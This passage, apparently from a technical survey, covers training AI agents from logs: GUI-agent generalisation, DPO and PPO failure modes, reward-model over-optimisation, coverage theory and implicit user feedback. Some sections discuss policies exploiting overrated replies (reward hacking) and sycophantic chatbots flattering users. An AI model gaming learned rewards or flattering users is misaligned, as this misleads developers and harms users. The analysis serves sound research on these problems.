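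| Training demonstrations | Random split | New tasks | New apps | New app categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| 1,000 | 57.6 | 51.7 | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| 10,000 | 69.6 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
| 13,604 | 70.8 | 59.6 | 58.5 | 57.4 |

With 100 demonstrations, the four scores were almost equal. Increasing the number to 13,604 raised the random-split score by 27.5 points but the other three by only 15 to 17. A developer who looked only at the random split would overestimate how much the extra data helped with unfamiliar apps.

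The last three columns are similar partly because their test sets overlap. A demonstration from a new category also counts as a new app and a new task. The study therefore shows that performance clearly drops outside the training domain, but it doesn't separate the effect of a new task from that of a new app.

The drop matters more for whole tasks. If steps succeed independently and the agent never recovers from an error, an agent with 70.8% step accuracy completes a five-step task $0.708^5 \approx 18\%$ of the time, and one with 57.4% accuracy completes it 6% of the time. Accuracy fell less, from 83.2% on the random split to 76.8% in new categories, when the model also received an instruction for each step, such as setting the hours to 6. This suggests that much of the difficulty is working out what to do in an unfamiliar app.

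Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, so Li and colleagues extended the trend to estimate how many demonstrations an agent would need to complete 95% of five-step tasks, which requires about 99% accuracy per step. They estimated 2 million inside the training domain and 150 million outside it. Collecting 150 million would take almost 10,000 years at the pace of the original project. The exact figures are unreliable because the trend lines cover fewer than 14,000 demonstrations, but the table already shows slower improvement outside the domain.

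Demonstrations have become easier to produce since then. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes a move from manual recording to generated examples that programs can check. Newer studies also usually test agents on a working phone or an emulator, a program that imitates one, rather than comparing their actions with a fixed recording. As *OpenMobile* (2026) points out, that comparison can't show whether an agent would recover from an error, and it can count a different but valid route as a failure.

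### Stale records and live practice

*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared training an agent on recorded data with training it through live practice. The 1.3-billion-parameter agent used emulated Android phones to look up information and search for products on real websites. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each version completed, according to an automated judge that closely matched human ratings.

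| Training | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human demonstrations | 14.6 | 17.7 |
| Filtered imitation of the agent's own recorded attempts | 50.7 | 45.8 |
| DigiRL on the agent's own recorded attempts | 62.8 | 45.8 |
| DigiRL on recorded attempts, then live practice | 71.9 | 67.2 |

The largest improvement came before any live practice. The second and third versions learned from a fixed log of about 1,500 attempts that the agent itself had made on recent versions of the websites, so the log included the agent's own mistakes and what followed them. The last version used roughly the same amount of data, with about 500 recorded attempts and 1,000 live ones. Live practice added 9 points on general tasks and 21 on shopping. Across these versions, the agent improved most consistently at recovering from mistakes.

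Bai and colleagues also measured the effect of time. They trained an agent on attempts from 1 to 3 June, froze it, and tested it on shopping tasks from 7 to 11 June. Its success rate gradually fell as websites and apps changed. A second copy kept training on new attempts and maintained its performance. That copy also had more practice, so stale data doesn't explain the whole difference, but the frozen agent's decline shows that a few days can be enough to lower performance. The researchers' recorded attempts were out of date by the time they began the live experiments.

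These tests used new instructions of the same kinds as those in training. The best agent scored higher on the test instructions than on the training instructions for general tasks, and only one point lower for shopping. These scores are weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar app.

### Live practice and unfamiliar apps

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) filled this gap in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, using *AndroidWorld* (2024), a benchmark of 116 task templates in 20 apps. A template such as "create a contact" can produce many tasks with different names and phone numbers. They started with UI-TARS-7B, a model already fine-tuned on recorded demonstrations, and trained it further through live interaction, using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. They repeated the experiment with three kinds of test.

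| What the test holds out | Gain in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Details, such as a contact's name | 21.8 |
| Whole templates, in familiar apps | 15.7 |
| Whole apps | 8.3 |

Testing on tasks that differ only in their details has the same weakness as a random split, because the agent has already practised every type of task in the test. Success on the training tasks kept rising after the scores on new templates and new apps had levelled off, so further practice mostly improved the agent on the types of task it had trained on. The 8.3-point gain in new apps is imprecise because it corresponds to only four of 48 test tasks. However, Gu and colleagues got the same gains on new templates and new apps with PPO instead of GRPO.

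Training on eight tasks from each new app raised the agents' success rate in those apps by 10.4 percentage points, but the training tasks came from the same templates as the test tasks.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CoAdapt-GUI*, used different templates for practice and testing within each new app. Updating the model's weights through practice raised success only from 38.6% to 40.0%. When the agent also wrote notes on procedures, common failures and ways to check its work, success rose to 52.9%. Most of the gain was in app categories the agent had seen in training, where success rose from 47.2% to 70.4%. In new categories it rose from 29.4% to 34.3%, a difference of two or three tasks out of about 50.

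### Narrow training without a log

If an agent trained by live practice still fails in other environments, the fixed log can't be the whole explanation.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran such a test with Llama-3.1-8B in four environments: WebShop (an online shop), ALFWorld (a household), SciWorld (a science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target). Because the untrained model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, they first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on a model's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then gave it live practice in one environment at a time. The table shows success rates in percent, and the last column averages the changes in the three environments where the agent did not practise.

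| Live practice in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | – |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 | −2.2 |

Every agent improved greatly in the environment it trained in and got worse in the other three. Narrow training can therefore harm performance elsewhere even when the agent learns from live experience. A developer who trains an agent in a simulator of one shop instead of on logs would still need to test it in another.

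Other results are less negative. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave two sizes of Qwen2.5 live practice in one of five environments. Practice raised scores in that environment by 15 to 79 points. The average change in the other four ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 6.7, and was positive in eight of the ten experiments. Some individual losses were large, though. For example, practice in a simulated grid world cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. The two studies used different base models and mixes of environments, which may explain why one found losses everywhere and the other found mostly small gains. In both, practice helped far more in the training environment than elsewhere. Xi and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of environments gave a better overall balance.

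#### Which training environments transfer better

Liu and colleagues linked the differences between their environments to how much information each observation contained and how difficult planning was. They measured the first by the length of the observation's text and the second by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting failures as 50 steps. Sokoban and SciWorld had long observations and required many steps. WebShop also had long observations but took fewer steps, and ALFWorld had the shortest observations. Realism mattered less than these two properties. Training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle gave the agent a higher score in SciWorld than training in ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld's household tasks are much more like laboratory work.

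Four environments are too few to establish a general rule, so the researchers changed one of the properties directly. They added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the observations in about half of the practice attempts. For the agent that practised in WebShop, the average score elsewhere rose from 13.3% to 17.7%, close to the 18.0% it had before practice. The ALFWorld and Sokoban agents gained only about one point. This is good evidence that extra text can help, but under the proposed explanation ALFWorld should have had more to gain, because WebShop's observations were already almost twice as long. The experiment did not change the difficulty of planning, so the evidence for that property is only a correlation.

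Fine-tuning on recorded data before practice also affected how well agents kept their skills in other environments. Practice on Sokoban reduced the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0% without the fine-tuning, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The fine-tuning data contained nothing from Sokoban, where the score after practice in WebShop stayed at about 13% without the fine-tuning but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. Recorded data can thus help an agent keep its skills in the environments the data covers, but make it more likely to lose them in others. Reasoning in text before each action helped too. An agent that practised in ALFWorld succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time if it reasoned first, but only 1.0% of the time if it didn't.

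### Do stronger models close the gap?

Most of the models above are small, and a more capable model might recognise a save button wherever it appears. Scores on familiar tests have risen very quickly. The best agent in *AndroidWorld*'s original 2024 experiments completed 30.6% of the tasks. *MobileRL* (Xu et al., 2026) reached 80.2% with a 9-billion-parameter model, and *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports 100%.

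The starting model also affects transfer. *MobileForge* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on tasks generated from *AndroidWorld*'s apps, then tested them on MobileWorld, a benchmark not used in training. The model that already specialised in operating screens reached 41.0%, while the general-purpose model improved less.

A high score on a familiar benchmark still doesn't show that an agent can use other apps. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 task templates in *AndroidWorld*'s original apps and in 41 others with the same functions. For example, an agent might have to set the same alarm in several clock apps. Across 13 agents, average success fell from 43.6% in the original apps to 31.4% in the others. The table shows success rates in percent for five of the agents. The middle columns cover tasks from *AndroidWorld*, and the last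 two cover tasks that Tran and colleagues wrote.

| Agent | *AndroidWorld* tasks, original apps | *AndroidWorld* tasks, other apps | New tasks, original apps | New tasks, other apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.1 | 52.1 | 79.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 47.8 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 42.5 | 28.8 | 39.8 | 28.7 |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9 | 28.6 | 23.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7 | 17.7 | 21.4 | 15.7 |
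| Average of all 13 | 46.0 | 32.7 | 45.2 | 31.4 |

Stronger models do better in the other apps. Gemini-3.1-Pro succeeds there more often than most of the agents do in the original ones. But it loses 29.0 points on *AndroidWorld*'s tasks, the largest drop of all, partly because a model scoring 21% can lose at most 21 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro keeps 64% of its original success rate on those tasks and 75% on the new ones, compared with averages of 71% and 69%. Its greater ability raises its scores in both sets of apps but doesn't consistently narrow the gap between them. Models released since then could have a smaller gap.

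UI Voyager-4B, a model trained specifically to operate screens, completes 53.9% of *AndroidWorld*'s tasks in the original apps but only 23.2% of the new tasks in those same apps. The two sets are about equally hard for the average agent, so this model has probably learned the benchmark's tasks more than the apps.

Tran and colleagues also gave some agents a list of sub-goals that would apply in any app. This raised success by 3.2 points in five categories and lowered it by 3.5 points in the other five. Having the sub-goals didn't solve the problem of finding and using the right controls.

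The other apps may be harder to use. People confirmed that each task was possible with the actions available to the agent, but not that it was equally easy in every app. The developers of many of these models have also not disclosed their training data, so the models may have trained on some of the "other" apps. Comparisons between benchmarks have the same problem. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* reports that UI-Venus-72B scores 65.9% on AndroidWorld and 16.4% on MobileWorld, but MobileWorld's tasks are longer and often involve several apps. Isolating the effect of unfamiliar apps would require two equally difficult groups of apps and a model known to have trained on only one group.

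### New users and later dates

There is much less evidence about new users. In these experiments, the researchers never compared an agent's performance on requests from a held-out group of people with its performance on requests from familiar users. Li and colleagues collected all their demonstrations from 20 crowdworkers. In the last four months of collection, they asked the workers to play 20 invented characters with different jobs, hobbies and families. This may have made the tasks more varied, but a worker playing a character may still phrase requests and use a phone as usual.

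Evidence on how agents cope with app changes over time is also limited, because researchers usually fix the version of every app so that others can repeat their tests. Tran and colleagues did this, which makes their comparison between apps fair but excludes the updates that a deployed agent would face. Bai and colleagues used live websites and could observe such changes, but only over several days and with one kind of agent.

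A business with a dated log can run part of the missing test itself. The kettle shop could train an agent on conversations from before its refund period changed and test it on later ones. It could also hold out all conversations with one group of customers and test the agent on those. A random split would put both refund rules and most returning customers in the training data, so the test wouldn't show how the agent handles a new rule or new customers.

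## How do errors arise in preferences learned from logged comparisons?

A developer whose log has no rewards can still ask people to compare replies. Suppose the kettle shop shows raters two replies to the same complaint: A offers a refund, and B asks the customer to post the kettle back first. Most raters choose A. They never see reply C, which promises a free kettle every year. Training must extend these choices to a judgement of everything the agent might write, including C. That judgement can be badly wrong, even though the method doesn't build value estimates on other value estimates.

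### From pairs to scores

Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply a score $s$. The probability that a person prefers A to B after history $h$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid h) = \frac{e^{s(h,A)}}{e^{s(h,A)} + e^{s(h,B)}} = \sigma\left(s(h,A) - s(h,B)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The developer trains the preference model by minimising $-\log \sigma(s(h,a^+) - s(h,a^-))$ over the logged pairs, where $a^+$ is the preferred reply and $a^-$ the rejected one. If 80% of raters choose reply A over reply B, A's score is $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ higher than B's. Developers usually add a KL penalty, like the one in the MIT chatbot study, when they tune the agent on these scores, for example with PPO.

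The comparisons determine only differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to one message doesn't change the probability that raters prefer one reply to another. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons between whole interactions. Those comparisons can't reveal a uniform shift in all returns, but the shift is harmless because the best policy stays the same. When raters compare single replies, each history can have its own unknown shift. An agent that adds up these scores over several turns could choose the wrong replies, because its replies affect which histories, and therefore which shifts, come next.

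The comparisons also leave C's score free, so the preference model has to extrapolate it.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the policy itself as the preference model. Let $\pi_0$ be the frozen starting model and $c$ the weight of the KL penalty. The policy with the highest average score after subtracting $c$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_0$ is

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid h)\, e^{s(h,a)/c}}{Z(h)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s(h,a) = c \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\pi_0(a \mid h)} + c \log Z(h)$$

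where $Z(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any policy therefore implies a score for every reply. $Z(h)$ cancels when one score is subtracted from another, which leaves the DPO loss for a single pair:

$$-\log \sigma\left(c \log \frac{\pi(A \mid h)}{\pi_0(A \mid h)} - c \log \frac{\pi(B \mid h)}{\pi_0(B \mid h)}\right)$$

Suppose the log contains one comparison, which A won, and the starting model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The table uses $c = 0.1$.

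| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Sensible | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.634 | 0.21 |
| Free kettles | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.498 | 2.23 |

The free-kettle policy has the lowest loss. The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, not on C's probability, and that ratio is 100 to 1 for the free-kettle policy and about 4 to 1 for the sensible one.

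*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which the starting model never writes C. A policy that writes C 90% of the time can still minimise the DPO loss. PPO cannot reach that policy, because its KL penalty covers the replies the agent writes during training, and the penalty for C would be infinite. When C starts at a probability of 0.1, the penalty is finite, so PPO could also drift towards C if its preference model overrated C enough.

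#### What limits the failure

The loss permits the free-kettle policy, but training won't necessarily produce it. A language model can't set the probability of each reply separately, since all replies depend on the same weights. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three replies described by two features, with values $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, the second and third replies differ in score by the same amount as the first and second, so learning the first difference also fixes the other. This extrapolation is correct if people's preferences are also linear in the features. Developers also reduce the risk by starting from a model that already writes replies like those in the log, using many overlapping comparisons and stopping training early.

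Even with these limits, DPO can make unlogged replies more likely. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight replies, and DPO raised the probability of one unlogged reply from 0.11 to 0.23. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on one comparison between two short sequences. DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

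Language models show a milder version of this. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that the preferred replies in the log became less likely during training in all their experiments. That isn't necessarily bad, because the best reply may be neither A nor B. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, quality first improved as the preferred replies became less likely, then declined.

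### Over-optimisation

As tuning continues, an agent increasingly writes replies that the preference model overrates. The learned score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Because tracking true quality with human raters would be expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a fixed "gold" preference model. They trained a second preference model on pairs labelled by the gold model, then tracked the gold score while optimising the second model's score.

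For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the preference model and its data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, quality rises until $d \approx 2.7$ and is back at its starting level by $d \approx 7.4$.

DPO has no separate preference model to exploit, yet Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in performance. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty weights for each method. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. With weak penalties, most models were at their best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost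 immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. The formula above fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

A developer would have trouble spotting the decline from the training data. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly were both only weakly related to the quality of its summaries.

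### Fixed and fresh comparisons

If errors arise because the log lacks certain replies, an obvious remedy is to have the current agent write new pairs of replies and then have those compared. Xu and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a dataset of replies labelled for safety and helpfulness, using a learned reward model to label the new pairs. They measured helpfulness relative to an existing safety-tuned model.

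| Training | Safe replies (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| The same, after imitating the dataset's safe replies | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| Also dropping pairs with two unsafe replies | 80.8 | +2.46 |
| Also dropping pairs with two safe replies | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| DPO on fresh pairs, one round | 86.7 | −3.22 |
| DPO on fresh pairs, four rounds | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5 | +1.69 |

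Fresh pairs made DPO as safe as PPO but much less helpful. In the first four rows, the results also depend heavily on the choice of fixed pairs and on the starting model.

On competitive programming problems, DPO did worse than imitation alone, even with fresh pairs. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems after imitation alone, 0.0% after DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs, 3.2% after DPO with fresh programs and 22.4% after PPO. The model trained with DPO on the dataset's programs produced many meaningless fragments of code. The labels came from test cases and were almost perfectly accurate, so wrong labels can't explain the poor result with fresh programs. However, PPO had the advantage of using the test results directly as a reward.

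#### Same labels, new replies

Tang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison at Google DeepMind. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human raters and labelled pairs of replies from four public datasets. Some agents trained directly on these pairs. Others wrote new replies throughout training, and a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs compared them, so the new replies added no information about the raters' preferences. The agents that wrote new replies still generally won more often at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Both groups eventually got worse. In the group that wrote new replies, this was partly because the smaller preference model became less accurate as the agent moved away from the original pairs.

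The researchers then saved all the pairs from a run with new replies, shuffled them and trained another agent on the result. This agent had the same coverage, but on three datasets it did little better than agents trained on the original pairs. On a dataset of general chat, it came close to training with new replies. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. An agent trained on pairs written by well-trained agents was only slightly better than the starting model, but having the starting model write the pairs did help. Good replies in the log are apparently less useful than replies close to what the agent would currently write.

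#### Newer results

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a reward model to label the pairs. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on a chat benchmark. The untuned model's win rate was 32.0%. Preference distillation learns from the reward model's estimated probability that each reply would win, and REBEL learns from the difference between the reward model's scores for the two replies.

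| Method | Fixed pairs (%) | Fresh pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 45.4 |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 44.0 |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 42.9 |

Fresh pairs helped every method, but DPO needed more than one round to benefit. After the first round it scored 39.8%, below the result for three passes over the fixed pairs. REBEL peaked at 43.8% in its third round and then declined, so fresh replies don't rule out over-optimisation. In a separate test on summaries, DPO with fixed pairs stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass, while DPO with fresh pairs improved significantly over five rounds.

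Fixed pairs may work better when the model writes them itself before tuning. *OffSeeker* (2026) builds such pairs for an agent that does long research tasks. The model attempts each task several times, and the developers pair the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest-scoring. This gives about 21,000 pairs for DPO and avoids online interaction during tuning.

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that new comparisons expose ranking mistakes that fixed pairs hide, but cover only the responses the agent produces. If the shop's agent never proposes a half refund, raters will never compare one with other responses.

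### Coverage theory

Coverage theory describes when the logged pairs are enough. Assume that the starting model wrote the pairs, and let $\epsilon$ be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the learned scores on its replies. For a new policy $\pi$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left|\text{score error}\right| \le \sqrt{C^\pi}\,\epsilon, \qquad C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\pi_0(a \mid h)}\right]$$

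The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ is 1 for the starting model, 1.37 for the sensible policy and 9.8 for the free-kettle policy. The average score error under the free-kettle policy can therefore be about three times $\epsilon$. If the starting model never wrote C, the coefficient would be infinite.

A method that simply chooses the policy with the best learned score could choose any policy, so its guarantee depends on the worst coverage coefficient among all policies. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs this global coverage. Reinforcement learning on fresh replies with a KL penalty needs good coverage only of policies near the starting model, because the penalty keeps the agent among them. In the paper's counterexample, DPO returns a policy that is infinitely bad by a measure that includes the KL penalty. The penalty is infinite, but the loss in true reward is limited because the theorem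 assumes bounded rewards.

Kim and colleagues studied how coverage changes during training. With fixed pairs from the starting model, the number of comparisons needed to get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows in proportion to $C/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case, where $C$ measures coverage. With fresh pairs each round, it grows in proportion to $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factors multiplying $C$ are 100 and 2.3. Fresh pairs help because each round improves the agent, and the improved agent's replies give more information about the best policy. The proof assumes single replies, a simple family of policies and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. It also can't explain why the same pairs worked worse in a different order in the shuffling experiment.

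### Penalties, caution and ensembles

Song and colleagues used their theory to design HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the logged pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabeled replies. In the three-reply example, a penalty weight above about 0.07 makes the sensible policy better than the free-kettle one. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. For general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO scored 8.09 out of 10 on a benchmark of two-turn conversations, which was better than DPO's 7.75 but no better than the untuned model's 8.10.

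In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty is too weak. If true scores lie between 0 and 1 and $c = 0.1$, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a reply up to $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as likely as it was under $\pi_0$. They add a chi-squared penalty, which is based on $C^\pi$ and limits this factor to roughly 11. Their method, χPO, replaces $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ in the DPO loss with $\pi/\pi_0 + \log(\pi/\pi_0)$.

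Suppose the starting model chooses among four replies. A standard refund is worth 0.5 and makes up half of its replies. Two rare offers, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing, each have a probability of 0.05. The fourth reply, also worth nothing, makes up the rest. In ten comparisons of two replies each, there is a 12% chance that neither rare offer appears. The learned scores may then rank the worthless offer above the valuable one.

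| Policy after the swap, $c = 0.1$ | Standard refund | Worthless rare offer | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

DPO can do better with a stronger penalty. When each method uses its best weight, the averages are about 0.34 and 0.37, so the gap is small in this case. However, Huang and colleagues show that DPO falls far behind as the number of comparisons grows and the two offers become correspondingly rarer. They also show that adding an imitation loss to DPO, a common safeguard, fails on the same example.

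In general, χPO's guarantee depends on how well the log covers the policy the developer hopes to match, not on the worst-covered policy. However, choosing the ideal penalty weight requires knowing that coverage, which the developer doesn't know. The new formula alone doesn't fix the three-reply example, because its loss still depends only on A and B and is still lower for the free-kettle policy. The proof requires a limit on how much the scores a policy implies for any two replies can differ, which rules out policies that shift too much probability to C.

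A more direct form of caution, known as pessimism, is to choose the reply whose lowest plausible value is highest. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains this principle. If the refund's estimated value is 0.7, give or take 0.1, and the half refund's is 0.9, give or take 0.5, a pessimistic agent offers the refund, because its lowest plausible value is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the half refund.

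For language models, the margin of error is hard to estimate. Developers can train several preference models, called an ensemble, and lower a reply's score when the models disagree. In work cited by Rafailov and colleagues, Coste and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles help mitigate over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that they mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. This method misses mistakes that all the models share, as does the dropout minimum in the MIT study.

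When labels are scarce, the developer can also choose more carefully which pairs to label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes a way to select which of the starting model's replies people should compare within a fixed budget, with a guarantee on the quality of the final policy.

### Scoring unfamiliar agent trajectories

Most of the evidence above concerns single replies. An agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its actions and their results, can contain hundreds of steps, and a comparison between two trajectories doesn't identify the step that made the difference. Process reward models address this by scoring each step. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), having people label every step of an agent's trajectory is too expensive, and process reward models trained for one domain often fail to generalise to other tasks or environments.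 The paper proposes calculating each step's score from an agent trained with reinforcement learning and the model it started from, much as DPO derives a score from two policies. This needs no separate scoring model, but the scores may reflect the trained agent's own mistakes.

Step scores can also mislead on familiar problems. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) tested two process reward models on maths and code solutions by Qwen2.5-7B. The scores tracked the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the soundness of the reasoning. Solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning scored about as well as good solutions, while mostly sound solutions with a wrong answer scored almost as badly as hopeless attempts. An agent that learned from such scores could pick up habits that succeed by chance and fail when the task changes.

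Some scoring models transfer to new material. *OpenReward* (2025) trained one to look up evidence before judging long answers. After 27,000 training examples, it substantially outperformed two other scoring models on benchmarks unlike its training data. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses the opening part of an agent's trajectory to predict whether the agent will succeed. It applies the same trained network to unfamiliar tasks and models, but a developer would still have to collect a few examples from each new task to adapt it.

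*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) introduces a benchmark for models that score whole trajectories of 2 to 64 turns. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same request and tools, so a scoring model has to compare how well the agent carried out the task in each. Even a high score would not show that the model withstands over-optimisation, because an agent tuned against it would produce trajectories unlike those in the benchmark.

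## Do users' logged reactions show what they want?

Developers ask raters to compare replies. Ordinary users rarely make such comparisons, but their behaviour may still reveal what they thought of a reply. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs up. Implicit feedback is anything else that may show an opinion, such as correcting the agent, thanking it, falling silent or coming back the next day. The MIT group used implicit feedback when it rewarded positive sentiment and laughter. Any of these reactions can mislead a developer who treats it as a reward.

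### What a reaction can hide

Few users leave ratings. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a message, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages get one. Hearts are concentrated in areas such as emotional conversations and personal writing, and users often give them when saying goodbye.

Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Suppose the kettle shop satisfies 9,000 of 10,000 customers. If 2% of the satisfied customers click thumbs up and 10% of the others click thumbs down, the log has 180 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down, an approval rate of 64%. A new agent that apologises more warmly might halve the number of unhappy customers who click. Approval would then rise to 78%, even though no more customers were satisfied.

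Follow-up messages contain more detail, but one message can serve several purposes. For example, a customer might write, "The refund period is 30 days, not 14. Please use simpler words. Do you also sell toasters?" The first sentence corrects something that would be wrong for any customer, the second expresses one person's preference, and the third is unrelated to the reply. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) separate these parts before training. Their method changes the model's default behaviour only in response to corrections, and trains a second component to decide when a preference applies.

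A user who has given up may thank the agent out of politeness. Thanks can also be sincere but mistaken, because users can't check some answers. If the agent says it has issued a refund but the payment fails, the customer may still thank it and leave, and the log would look the same as if the refund had gone through.

Silence is just as ambiguous, since a customer may stop writing because the problem is solved or because the agent is useless. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat, end after a single reply. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) discards conversations without a follow-up. This avoids guessing what silence means but also removes everyone who gave up after the first reply. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed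 that a chatbot was flattering them and stopped talking to it except for practical tasks. A log may contain no complaint from such users.

Continued use may not show what users want either. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often. People may also return to a chatbot that harms their judgement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which sycophantic replies, which tell users what they want to hear, made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People still rated these replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

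### Feedback in WildChat and LMSYS

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for implicit feedback in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from a website where people compare models. They counted praise as positive feedback. Negative feedback included rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with or without a correction, and asking for missing information. In 109 conversations, they labelled every user message after the first. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same messages in about half of these conversations. They agreed fairly well on whether a message was positive, negative or neither, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

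The second user message contained feedback in 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations and in 43 of the 74 usable LMSYS conversations. Feedback appeared in more than half of later messages, and most of it was negative. These figures exclude people who left after one reply. The LMSYS figure is probably higher than the rate across the whole log, because those conversations came from an earlier collection of feedback examples.

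Finding feedback automatically was much harder. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with examples, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The researchers used this method to select training data, so many of the messages they treated as complaints may not have been complaints.

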